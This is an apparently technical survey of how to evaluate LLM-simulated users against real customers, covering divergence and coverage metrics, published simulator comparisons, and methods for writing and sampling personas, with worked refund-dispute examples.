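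Two simulated populations can both have a Vendi score of 8 even if one contains eight kinds of customer that the shop serves every day and the other contains eight kinds it has never seen. No calculation on the simulated conversations alone can show which population resembles the shop's real customers.

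## Comparing simulated users with real ones

To find out whether a simulated population resembles a shop's customers, a developer needs real customer conversations and a way to compare them with the simulated ones. The comparison should show separately which customer behaviours the simulated users leave out and which behaviours they add.

### Turning conversations into distributions

Mehri and colleagues developed a method for this and applied it to 24 simulators. Their reference population came from WildChat, from which they drew 5,000 English conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. For each of the two tasks, the method has six steps:

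1. A language model extracts the user goal from every real conversation.
2. The simulator receives the same goals and talks to a fixed assistant, which produces one simulated conversation for each real one.
3. A language model describes the user's behaviour in every conversation, real or simulated. Its prompt bans words that reveal the topic, so it has to write "the target artifact" instead of naming a program or an essay.
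4. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers.
5. A clustering algorithm called k-means, which puts nearby points together, sorts the real and simulated users into 500 shared groups.
6. The shares of real users in the 500 groups form one distribution, and the shares of simulated users form the other.

The descriptions cover six facets of behaviour. Four concern the whole conversation: how users make requests, how they respond to the assistant, what background they provide, and their communication style. The other two label what each message does. One uses DAMSL, a general scheme that records, for example, whether a message advances the task or rejects what came before. The other uses 12 labels, such as "inform", "negate" and "thank", adapted from the Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) dataset.

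### Measuring the gap between two distributions

An invented example with four groups instead of 500 shows how the measures work. A shop's agent refuses a refund, and customers react as follows:

| Reaction | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 40% | 85% |
| Dispute the refusal | 30% | 13% |
| Leave | 20% | 1% |
| Ask for a manager | 10% | 1% |

Triaridis and colleagues compared prompts by cluster coverage, the share of groups containing real users that also contain at least one simulated user. Here it is 100% if the simulated sample is large enough to include both someone who leaves and someone who asks for a manager. Cluster coverage ignores how many users fall in each group, so it measures only support coverage.

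Distribution overlap measures how closely the simulated and real distributions match. It is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each group, here 0.40 + 0.13 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.55. Subtracting this from 1 gives the total variation distance, 0.45, which means that 45% of the simulated customers would have to react differently for the two distributions to match.

Mehri and colleagues use KL divergence, which also appears as the penalty in preference training. It depends on which distribution comes first:

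forward KL = the sum, over all groups, of real share × ln(real share / simulated share)

backward KL = the sum, over all groups, of simulated share × ln(simulated share / real share)

Forward KL is high when simulated users rarely do what real users often do (low recall). In the example it is 0.78, and customers who leave contribute the most, at 0.2 × ln(20) = 0.60. Backward KL is high when simulated users often do things that real users do less often (low precision). In the example it is 0.48, mostly because far too many simulated customers accept.

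Forward KL becomes infinite if simulated users never show a behaviour that some real users do. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JS = ½ × KL(real, average) + ½ × KL(simulated, average)

The result is 0.13 in the example. Either error can raise JS, so its value doesn't show which one occurred. With natural logarithms, JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no group in common.

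The KL values that Mehri and colleagues report don't follow from these definitions alone. JS can never exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, which is 0.31 in the example. For GPT-5.4 on coding, this limit is 0.13, yet the reported JS is 0.248. Smoothing probably explains this. To avoid empty groups, the researchers apply a constant of 1/500 to their KL-based metrics. If they added it to each group's share, the 500 constants together would weigh as much as the data, and each distribution would become an even mixture of itself and a uniform one. Mixing the example's two distributions over four reactions in the same way lowers both KL values to about 0.11, while the unsmoothed JS stays at 0.13, so JS exceeds a quarter of the KL sum, as it does in the published results.

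The paper doesn't spell out this step, so its figures are best compared only with one another. Smoothing this heavy would also nearly erase the difference between forward and backward KL, so the gap of at most 0.06 between them for the full behaviour descriptions is weak evidence that simulators miss and invent behaviour to the same extent.

### Results for 24 simulators

Even a perfect simulator would not score zero, because two samples of real users differ by chance. To estimate the size of this difference, Mehri and colleagues matched every real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. The JS divergence between the two sets of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Chance accounts for roughly this much, because two random samples of n users from one population, sorted into k groups, have a JS divergence of about (k − 1) / (4n), which is 0.025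 here.

The table shows JS divergence from real users for ten of the simulators. HumanLM-opinion and UserLM-8b are small models trained to imitate people.

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.364 | 0.520 |
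| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulator was almost nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other. On writing, the best was about 20 times as far, and the worst was close to the maximum distance of 0.69, so real and simulated users were hardly ever in the same group. UserLM-8b's lead on writing should be treated with caution because its training data also came from WildChat. Pairing simulators that behave differently narrowed the gap in some cases.

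Larger models were consistently better only in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one. In a small test on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than its post-trained version (0.557 against 0.609, where lower is closer). This fits the evidence that post-training narrows behaviour, but the test covered only one pair of models on one task.

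The gap also varied by facet. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, it was 0.126 for requests, 0.202 for background information and 0.550 for communication style. Simulators in general were closest to real users on requests and background information, and furthest from them on style and dialogue acts. Gemini's gap was larger still on the SGD labels, at 0.676. But two sets of real users differed by 0.321 on that facet, against about 0.03 on the others, so the SGD results can't be compared directly with the rest.

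### Behaviour that simulators miss and invent

Developers can't tell from a divergence score what to fix, so Mehri and colleagues looked for groups with mostly real users, mostly simulated users, or similar numbers of both. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro's coding conversations to extract the words that distinguished the descriptions in each kind of group.

- Gemini reproduced much of the work of solving a problem. Like real users, it asked for alternatives, rejected proposed solutions and pointed out errors.

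- It missed terse messages, commands, and exchanges in which the user treats the assistant purely as a tool.

- It invented enthusiasm. Its users were too positive and too grateful, and they greeted the assistant and said goodbye too often.

The terms typical of missed behaviour include "did respond" and "evaluation occurred". They probably come from descriptions of people who gave one instruction and never replied, with the word "not" filtered out. If so, the behaviour Gemini misses includes silence after the first answer, which a developer could easily overlook because there is no message to read.

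The result for rejected solutions also shows that, at least in coding tasks, a strong model simulating a user pushes back, though more warmly than people do. The claim that simulated users never do so is therefore too broad.

### Whether the method captures behaviour

Mehri and colleagues tested whether the groups are meaningful by showing 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This supports the grouping, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate, because the students didn't read any conversations.

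The ranking of simulators changed little when the researchers varied other parts of the method. Correlations between rankings were at least 0.80 across three embedding models, 0.95 across three clustering algorithms, and 0.94 when they used between 50 and 2,000 groups instead of 500. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, generated all the descriptions, and the researchers acknowledge that the method needs a capable model.

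The description step made the largest difference. When raw transcripts were embedded instead, GPT-5.4's divergence on coding fell from 0.248 to 0.054, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.427 to 0.042. This reversed their order and made Haiku look closer to real users than GPT-5.4. UserLM-8b ranked seventh of 24 on coding with descriptions but last with raw transcripts. The drop was proportionally smaller on writing, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.479 with descriptions and 0.282 with raw transcripts.

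Some of the measured gap may come from how the comparison was set up. The real users talked to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, and people react to what an assistant does. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't account for this, because both sets talked to the same family of assistants. Extracting a goal also discards context that the real user had, such as earlier attempts at the task. A developer with recent logs can avoid the difference in assistants by running simulated users against the assistant that the real users talked to.

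### Coverage without groups

Clustering needs a lot of data, and its results depend on where the boundaries between groups fall. A simpler approach compares individual users directly. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, use one to judge Persona Policies, their method for generating persona text. They describe each user by 19 numbers, including words per message and the rates of short messages, clarifying questions and pushback. Their coverage score is

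coverage = 1 − (A + B) / (2 × D), or 0 if this is negative

where A is the average distance from each real user to the nearest simulated user, B is the average distance from each simulated user to the nearest real user, and D is the average distance between two real users. A is large when the simulated population lacks some kinds of real user, and B is large when it contains users unlike any real one. This is a two-sided version of the Chamfer distance, which the one-sided measure of spread inside a population resembles. Since A and B can offset each other in the total, a developer should look at both.

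The score doesn't reflect how common each kind of user is. If real customers are of two kinds, a simulated population with 99 of one kind and one of the other can get a perfect score. Even a small group of real people scores below 1, because a few people can't be close to everyone in the reference population. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of real and simulated users. For τ²-bench tasks, Chopra and colleagues calculate the score for real people from three conversations per task.

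### Scores that a uniform population can pass

Many comparisons use averages, which can match even when the simulated users have all collapsed into one type. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares behaviours with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of the two rates) / (the sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o almost never wrote messages of three words or fewer, so it scores only about 7 on that behaviour.

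A simulator can get a perfect Dice score without resembling any real user, because it only has to match the average. In a hypothetical population, half of the real users are never polite and the other half are polite in 30% of their messages. A simulator that makes every user polite in 15% of their messages matches the average exactly and gets a perfect score. The table shows this simulator's results on other measures.

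| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dice coefficient | The two average rates | 100 out of 100 |
| Overlap over messages | The share of all messages that are polite | 100% |
| Mann–Whitney test | Whether values in one population tend to be higher | No difference |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | The largest gap between the shares of users at or below any value | 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
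| Wasserstein distance | How far users' values must move, on average, to match the other distribution | 15 percentage points |
| Chamfer coverage | Each user and the nearest user in the other population | 0 out of 1 |
| Overlap over users | The share of users at each rate | 0% |

The first three measures do not detect the problem. Overlap appears twice because, like entropy, it can detect the problem only when the developer counts users rather than messages.

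This weakness affects the User-Sim Index, the study's overall score for resemblance to people. The index averages six parts, each out of 100. Four are average Dice scores for communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matches its rate with people at each of five levels of task difficulty. The last compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's ratings. None of the four behavioural parts measures how much users differ from one another, so a high index doesn't rule out simulated users who all behave alike.

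The index can still show where simulated users' average behaviour differs from that of real users. DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index, scored 87.6 for reactions to errors, close to the human score of 93.5. It scored only 45.1 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

Simulator rankings also depend on the task and the measure, so a simulator validated on one kind of conversation may not suit another. HumanLM-opinion nearly tied for first place on coding in Mehri and colleagues' results, but on τ-bench it had the lowest index of the 16 simulators in the main results, at 46.9. Acting out a detailed customer role demands more instruction-following than pursuing a coding goal, which may explain much of the difference.

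### Whether the match holds with a different assistant

Developers usually want to test a new assistant, but their data from real users comes from conversations with an old one. Google Research designed ConvApparel to check whether simulated users react to such a change as people do. In this dataset, 897 paid participants looked for clothes and shoes in 4,146 conversations with a shopping assistant. Without telling them, the researchers sent about a fifth of the tasks to a version that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched poorly. Participants afterwards rated how they had felt at each turn, and reported frustration was more than twice as high with the bad version.

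The researchers compared three simulators built on Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also saw three similar real conversations at every turn, and the third had been fine-tuned on real conversations. In the main test, the second and third simulators drew only on conversations with the good assistant and were then tested with the bad one. Like real users, they expressed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator largely stayed polite and patient. This is encouraging for simulators based on real data, though the test covered only one kind of bad assistant.

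A language model judged frustration from the transcripts. Its ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' own (0.165 for satisfaction and 0.168 for frustration), and human observers did no better. The test therefore measures the frustration visible in a conversation, which can differ considerably from what a customer feels.

Google Research also compared the distributions of measures such as conversation length and words per message, using the Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. Separate groups of people were statistically indistinguishable, while all three simulators differed from people on most measures. The two simulators that used real conversations were usually closer to people.

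A third check used a classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones. On a scale where 1 means certainly human, it gave simulated conversations an average of 0.004. But another classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so wording alone is enough to distinguish most simulators from humans. The score also depends on which simulators the classifier was trained on. One trained only on the prompted simulator gave the fine-tuned simulator's conversations an average of 0.963, while one trained on the fine-tuned simulator gave them 0. Because the classifier scores each conversation separately, it can't detect a lack of variety across conversations.

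### Whether users vary by topic as people do

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents realsim, a framework that tests whether simulated users behave differently across tasks, as people do between writing a poem and asking about a medical condition. Realsim contains about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, taken from WildChat and a similar collection called LMSYS-1M. It compares real and simulated users on eight aspects: what they want from each message, the feedback they give, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors. It measures the differences with total variation distance for labels and Wasserstein distance for counts.

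Prompted simulators gave far more positive feedback than real users and revealed more about themselves. With a generic persona, GPT-4o-mini's total variation distance from real users on feedback was 45.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UserLM-8b. Personas written to fit the task made disclosure less realistic. GPT-5.2's distance on personal details rose from 58.0 to 91.5 points, and its simulated users wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users.

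Equal averages can hide different distributions. GPT-4o-mini's conversations and the real ones both averaged 7.01 user messages, but the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of message counts was 0.91 messages. The intent and feedback labels, however, come from individual messages, so the distances for those aspects have the same limitation as overlap over messages.

Liu and colleagues measured variation across topics by calculating how often a behaviour occurred in each of the 16 domains and correlating the real and simulated rates. UserLM-8b had one of the closest overall distributions of emotion but the lowest correlation across domains, at 0.47, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with task-specific personas. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when inventing brand names, but UserLM-8b did not reproduce this difference. A simulated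 population can therefore match real users' overall mix of behaviour without matching it within individual topics. UserLM-8b's generally good results are again uncertain because its training data overlaps with the reference population.

### Testing the measures with planted failures

A measure of simulator quality is useful only if its score falls when the simulator gets worse. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) damaged simulated users in ten ways and checked which sets of measures reliably gave them lower scores. Some of the damaged users approved broken work, stopped early, gave all their requirements at the start, pursued a different goal or favoured a particular agent.

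Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten failures. The behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after finding these gaps and counted a failure as detected if any one of its measures responded.

Their set works at three levels. It checks whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether the population behaves like the real one, and whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and persona of the real person it represents. The population level has four parts:

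- Action distribution is the overlap between the shares of messages that report a bug, refine a request and so on.

- Interaction dynamics divides the smaller average by the larger for five statistics, such as words per message and messages per session.

- Outcome sensitivity compares how much more often users respond negatively after an agent makes an error.

- Information provenance compares how much of the task information comes from the user and how much from the agent.

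All four use averages or pooled messages, so simulated users who all behave alike could still score well on them. None of the ten failures makes users more alike, so the experiment doesn't test for mode collapse. The individual level offers some protection against rewarding uniform users, because a simulator that plays everyone the same way can't match many different personas.

The experiment also shows that a population score can improve when simulated users behave worse. The undamaged simulated users wrote more messages than real ones, so cutting their conversations short made them look more human, even though they then stopped before checking the work. The population measures also could not distinguish damaged from undamaged populations when up to half of the users approved broken work. They could do so only when every user approved it.

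Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best at all three levels. The simulator from τ²-bench scored 82 out of 100 for population behaviour but 33 for ranking agents. The one from the SimulatorArena benchmark scored 79 for behaviour and had the best ranking score, 57. A developer who uses simulated users to choose between agents therefore needs to check the rankings as well as the behaviour.

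### Choosing the reference population

All of these scores measure how closely simulated users resemble a particular set of people. If the assistant will serve different people, a simulator with a better score can be worse at imitating them. For a shop, the best reference data are recent conversations between its own customers and an assistant similar to the one under test.

WildChat is convenient, but it probably contains too many people in software, and it leaves out many kinds of user, such as customers with an order to return or money to lose. People had to agree to the release of their conversations, so it probably contains less about private matters than ordinary use does. Liu and colleagues warn that its conversations may not represent how people use chatbots now. Researchers narrow it further, as Mehri and colleagues did by keeping only English conversations on two tasks.

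Filtering out short conversations removes users who give up early, whom simulators already miss. Liu and colleagues selected conversations in which the user spent at least four messages on one task, and they didn't let simulated users stop before the fourth. That suits a study of long conversations, but it excludes real and simulated users who give up after the first answer. Developers should check what a filter removes before using the remaining conversations as the standard.

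Other sources have different gaps. The τ-bench participants were paid to play a role, and the ConvApparel participants were paid contractors who shopped as if for themselves. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used 351 sessions from 348 real users in 23 languages, but these people were building things such as apps and games, so the sessions are weak evidence of how someone disputes a refund.

A developer should keep the conversations used to build a simulator separate from those used to judge it, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend. Splitting the second set in half and comparing the halves gives a floor for every score. If there are few conversations, there must also be few groups. With 300 conversations in each half, chance alone produces a JS divergence of about 0.04 with 50 groups and 0.01 with 10. With 500 groups, most would be nearly empty, and the two halves of the shop's own customers would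 look like different populations.

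## Writing and sampling personas

Developers building a new assistant usually have no real customer conversations to copy, so they have to base simulated users on written personas. The quickest option is to download a collection of personas. For more control, they can set values for a list of traits, or run a program that writes a whole population of personas to cover those traits.

### Ready-made collections

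In 2024, Ge and colleagues built PersonaHub, a collection of a billion personas, by having a language model derive descriptions of people from web text. In 2025, NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas, a large collection that matches US population statistics. Each of its personas has 22 fields, including age, education, skills, hobbies and career goals.

PersonaHub personas did not widen the range of behaviour for most of the models Triaridis and colleagues tested, perhaps because the personas describe who someone is but not how they act. For example, a model might be asked to play a dental hygienist who gardens and then a retired welder who restores motorcycles, each of whom is refused a refund by a shop. It may play its usual courteous customer both times, and the only difference may be that the welder mentions a motorcycle once.

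Occupation and background also seem to be a small part of what people need to know to predict someone's choice. In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from the scripts of three American sitcoms. The answers all depend on the person, such as whether someone would form a band. Annotators knew the character's age, gender and relationship to the questioner, and listed what else might decide the answer. Personality made up 28.9% of their list, further details of the relationship 25.2%, tastes 19.3%, and attributes such as income, occupation and cultural background only 6.0%. The last figure is lower because the annotators already knew age and gender. Sitcom characters also make more decisions about friends than about practical matters such as refunds.

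Questionnaire results also suggest that demographic detail adds little to the range of answers. Paglieri and colleagues had 100 personas answer questions on each of ten topics. Nemotron personas covered 31% of the possible range of answers, not much more than the 23% covered by personas with only a name. But the test was somewhat unfair to Nemotron, because its present-day Americans had to answer as Viking warriors and as villagers during the Salem witch trials.

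### Trait vectors

A trait vector is a list of numbers that describes one simulated user, such as 0.2 for patience and 0.9 for assertiveness. The scheme that Khedar and colleagues published in September 2026 has 23 entries, and a program turns them into a prompt as follows:

1. It draws six facts about the customer, such as age, device and language proficiency, from fixed probabilities. Each fact adds a line of guidance. A customer in India, for example, uses rupees and may mention local payment methods.
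2. It picks one of eight profiles, such as "tech-savvy" or "error-prone", which sets starting values between 0 and 1 for twelve behavioural traits. It then adds random noise to each trait, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so about 95% of values stay within 0.16 of the profile.
3. It sets five emotional states and adjusts them to the situation. A disputed charge adds 0.25 to frustration and takes 0.20 off trust.
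4. It sorts each trait and emotional state into low (below 0.35), medium or high (0.70 and above) and inserts a written instruction for that level. The one for high assertiveness begins "Direct, demanding, knows what they want".

The model does not receive the numbers, so customers with a patience of 0.36 and 0.69 get the same instruction. Seven more rules describe how traits combine. For instance, an impatient, assertive customer escalates quickly when blocked.

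These instructions describe conduct, unlike a job or a hobby, and a developer can change one without changing the others. But even with the noise, every customer stays close to one of eight profiles, so customers who fall between profiles will be rare however many personas the program draws. The emotional states also stay fixed for the whole conversation, so a customer doesn't get angrier as the agent makes more mistakes.

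A separate setting controls how the customer words the opening message, from a simple request to one so vague that it contains no terms from the business. For the three personas with published figures, agents reached the goal 17 to 25 percentage points less often after a vague opening than after a simple one. With simple openings, the largest gap between those personas was 14 points. A single instruction about how the customer behaves can therefore affect results as much as the rest of the persona.

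The evidence for the emotional states is weaker. The "power user" persona pushed back in 23% more turns when disputing a charge than when checking out, which Khedar and colleagues attribute to the adjusted emotions. But a dispute gives any user more reason to push back. A fair test would run the same dispute with and without the adjusted emotions.

### Spreading users evenly over the axes

A developer can treat each trait as an axis and place users evenly over the whole space, instead of starting from profiles. Independent random draws often leave gaps in that space when there are few users. If eight users get random values on two axes, there is a 38% chance that at least one of the four combinations of high and low is missing.

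Quasi-random sampling avoids most such gaps by using a fixed sequence in which each new point tends to fall where earlier ones left room. The table shows the first eight points of a Sobol sequence, a standard choice, shifted slightly so that no value is zero. The axes run from 0 to 100. Patience determines how many setbacks (refusals or errors) a customer tolerates. Disclosure determines what the opening message contains.

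| User | Patience | Disclosure | When the customer leaves | What the opening message contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | After the first setback | Only that something is wrong |
| 2 | 56 | 56 | After the third setback | The item and the order number |
| 3 | 81 | 31 | Never | The item |
| 4 | 31 | 81 | After the second setback | Everything, including the preferred refund |
| 5 | 44 | 44 | After the second setback | The item |
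| 6 | 94 | 94 | Never | Everything, including the preferred refund |
| 7 | 69 | 19 | After the third setback | Only that something is wrong |
| 8 | 19 | 69 | After the first setback | The item and the order number |

Each level of patience and each level of disclosure occurs twice, as does each combination of high or low patience with high or low disclosure. Most simulators produce customers like User 6 by default, so the developer would otherwise seldom see customers like the other seven.

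The last two columns matter as much as the sampling. If a prompt only sets patience to 31, without specifying how an impatient person behaves, the model may just produce a slightly less cheerful tone.

Spacing users evenly gets harder with more axes. Five axes have 32 combinations of high and low, and the twelve behavioural traits of Khedar and colleagues have 4,096, so a small population leaves out most combinations. The sampler also can't filter out combinations that make no sense, and it produces rare kinds of customer as often as common ones. Two of the eight users here leave after the first setback, which is probably far too many for a real shop, so a developer who wants a realistic average has to reweight the results.

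### How a Persona Generator works

A Persona Generator is a program that takes a description of a setting, a list of axes and a number, and writes that many personas. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the idea in February 2026. They used an automated search to improve the program's code so that developers can apply the finished program to settings that the search did not cover.

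To run and test the search, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 questionnaires modelled on four established psychological tests. For each questionnaire, it expanded a short description into a setting, proposed two or three axes, and wrote statements that measure each axis. A questionnaire about advanced AI taking over office work in 2035, for example, has one axis for how threatening people find it and another for how much opportunity they see. The researchers used 30 questionnaires for the search and 10 for validation, and held out 10 for the final test.

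Every generator works in two stages. In the first, a language model writes a brief description of each persona and assigns it a rough position on the axes. The model writes these descriptions one after another, with the earlier ones in its context, so it can make each new persona different. In the second stage, the model expands each description into a full persona. The first stage has already set how the personas differ, so the expansions can run in parallel to save time.

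The search started from three hand-written programs. One generated formative memories from childhood onwards, which is the standard method in Concordia, Google DeepMind's library for simulating people. Another worked in smaller batches. The third chose the positions by quasi-random sampling and used the language model only to put them into words.

To score a program, Gemma 3 27B played 25 of the program's personas for each questionnaire. Before responding to each statement, the model reasoned about the kind of situation, the kind of person the persona was, and what such a person would do. Each persona's average answers determined its position on the axes, and the population was scored on six measures of spread, including coverage and hull volume.

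AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves code by trial and selection, ran the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote parts of a program, the new version went through the same scoring, and AlphaEvolve kept the versions that did best on any of the six measures. The search ran for 500 iterations in ten separate groups of programs, and AlphaEvolve periodically replaced the weakest groups with copies from the strongest. This took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma. Paglieri and colleagues released the best programs, so developers don't have to repeat the search.

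Most of the best programs had four changes in common:

- They wrote personas in the first person.
- They used quasi-random sampling in the first stage.
- They described beliefs and rules of thumb for everyday decisions instead of childhood memories.
- They gave concrete examples of how the persona behaves in different situations.

A developer can make these changes by hand. A persona for the shop might read, "If a shop turns me down, I ask why once, and if the answer is a policy, I close the window." Using the first person may be the least important change, since the program with the best average coverage produced third-person personas.

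### Results of Persona Generators

Paglieri and colleagues compared the best generator with four other sources of personas: Nemotron-Personas, the Concordia method, names alone, and "Diversity Prompting". For the last, Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a coding agent and rewrote the starting program once, with the same aim of making personas diverse.

One test was the earlier personality comparison with 1,000 people, which used a Big Five questionnaire. In two others, 25 personas reacted to a product, and a language model collected their complaints. The products were the meal-delivery app from the first section and an assistant that proposes a standard plan for moving to London, with a flat at £1,800 a month and a visa checklist. The last two columns show the share of all known complaints that each source raised.

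| Source of personas | Human Big Five range covered | KL divergence from people | Meal-app complaints | Relocation complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Persona Generator | 62.9% | 0.99 | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Diversity Prompting | 54.1% | 2.16 | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 51.5% | 3.00 | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia | 44.0% | 3.73 | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 5.03 | 15.7% | 46.9% |

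The generator covered more of the human range than any other source, though a separate sample of people covered 91.1%. It also came closest to matching how often each combination of traits occurs among people, even though the search rewarded only spread. The other populations were so concentrated around typical personalities that spreading them out improved both measures. Spreading out a population that is already wide may not improve both, because it would make rare people too common.

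The comparison with Nemotron is uneven because a generator receives the axes as input and can write personas that differ on exactly the traits being tested, whereas Nemotron's collection is fixed. This also affected the relocation test, where Nemotron's American personas did much worse than they had with the meal app. The generated personas raised problems such as visa dates that could clash with school enrolment and deposits due before the first salary arrives.

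Diversity Prompting did surprisingly well for a single rewrite. Its result for the meal app was within the margin of error of the best generator's. A developer who asks a capable coding model to write a two-stage generator may therefore get much of the benefit without any search.

All the complaint percentages depend on a list pooled from the five sources, so a problem that none of them raised doesn't count as missed.

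The questionnaire results need more caution because a persona can contain the answers. One sample persona, a former electrician, includes the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and the questionnaire measures threat appraisal. A model that reads this and strongly agrees that AI is a threat is mostly repeating what the persona says. The product tests avoid this problem, but they collect reactions to a plan rather than behaviour over several turns with an assistant that makes mistakes.

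The main questionnaire results also come from a single search, so another run might find better or worse programs. Language models made all the systematic judgements of realism, and Paglieri and colleagues list human evaluation as a next step.

### Whether richer personas make users more alike

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail to personas made them less distinct from one another inside the models tested, contrary to what many developers assume. They started with personas giving only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered questions about advertising, websites and everyday life. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over all of a persona's answers to get one list of numbers per persona, then measured the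 average distance between these lists.

| Persona contains | Qwen 72B, tuned | Qwen 72B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| + education | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| + decision style | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| + background | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The distance fell by 59% in the tuned model and 35% in the base model. It also fell in two other model families, again more after tuning. In the tuned Qwen model, the average distance was 6.8 between PersonaHub personas and 5.2 between Nemotron personas, both smaller than the distance between people described only by age and gender.

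When the researchers kept the attributes the same and lengthened the text from 12 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 2,000, the distance rose and fell without a clear trend, so length wasn't the cause.

The distances may shrink even if the users don't behave more alike. If a model's activations roughly average the persona's traits, each trait has less weight in a longer persona. An average of five independent traits varies about 37% less than an average of two, even if every trait still affects the decisions it is relevant to. This could explain the 23% to 35% drops in the base models, but not the 54% to 59% drops in the tuned ones.

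Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested how personas affect a model's predictions. Simulated people defined only by age and gender predicted with 70.0% accuracy whether a marketing email would get many clicks, compared with 58.6% for detailed profiles of a company's ideal customers. This is a reason not to add detail to personas, but the score measures how well a group predicts an average response, and profiles of ideal customers describe a narrow group. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much individual users differ.

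Survey research supports similar advice. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write varied personas for each demographic group and compared them with a one-line prompt such as "You are Male". The one-line prompt came closer to real answers in four of five surveys, as measured by total variation distance. Personas based on people's film reviews or shopping histories also rarely beat it. These comparisons, too, use each group's overall answers, not the range of people within it.

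### Whether models act on the traits they receive

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture of detailed personas. The benchmark tests whether one trait, among hundreds of other details about a person, affects what a model does. Its 2,460 tasks cover 867 traits, and no task mentions the trait it tests.

In one example, the persona is a vegan who needs dinner. The model may have to fill in a food survey, ask an assistant for suggestions, order from a restaurant website or use a desktop app. In the chat version, the model plays the user, and the assistant keeps suggesting dishes with animal products. The model passes only if it refuses them all. Code checks about four-fifths of the results, and a language model judges the rest.

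Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 84.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 82.9%, Gemini 3.7 Flash with 82.7% and GPT-6 Astra with 82.1%. The lowest score among the 20 models was 50.5%. Chat was the hardest format for 15 of them. The median pass rate for tasks involving food preferences was 81.2% in surveys but 49.3% in chat, where models often gave in to the other side's suggestions. A simulated customer with firm preferences may abandon them when an agent politely proposes something else.

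Weaker models did much worse on tasks that test several traits at once. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, scored 74.4% on single traits but 45.7% on these tasks. Such a drop could occur even if traits don't interfere with one another. A model that follows each trait independently 74.4% of the time will follow two together 55% of the time and three 41% of the time.

The headline score also doesn't show how much the persona changed the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues report no runs without a persona, so a model that would order the vegetable curry without one still passes the vegan test. They also didn't compare the models with real people. More than half of the tasks concern interests such as food, media and sport, and only a few concern communication, which matters more for simulating customers. The benchmark doesn't measure hesitation, partial disclosure or giving up, which Huang and colleagues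 name as subjects for future work.

### How the two findings fit together

The two studies appear to disagree because they measured different things. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that added detail makes personas more alike, but they averaged a model's internal state over many questions, most of which have little to do with any particular trait. Huang and colleagues found that models pick a single trait out of hundreds of details, using tasks designed so that one trait decides the outcome.

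Both results can therefore be true of the same model. Suppose a shop has two simulated customers with long biographies, and only one is vegan. They may behave almost identically when returning an office chair but order different lunches. The average distance between their behaviours would be small, and the vegan customer would still pass the benchmark.

The benchmark is evidence against the stronger claim that detail generally obscures a trait. Its models are also newer than most of those in the other study, which may explain part of the difference. But neither study establishes how detail affects the range of behaviour in a conversation. Testing that would require giving the same simulated users short and long versions of their personas, keeping the goals and the assistant the same, and counting what they do.

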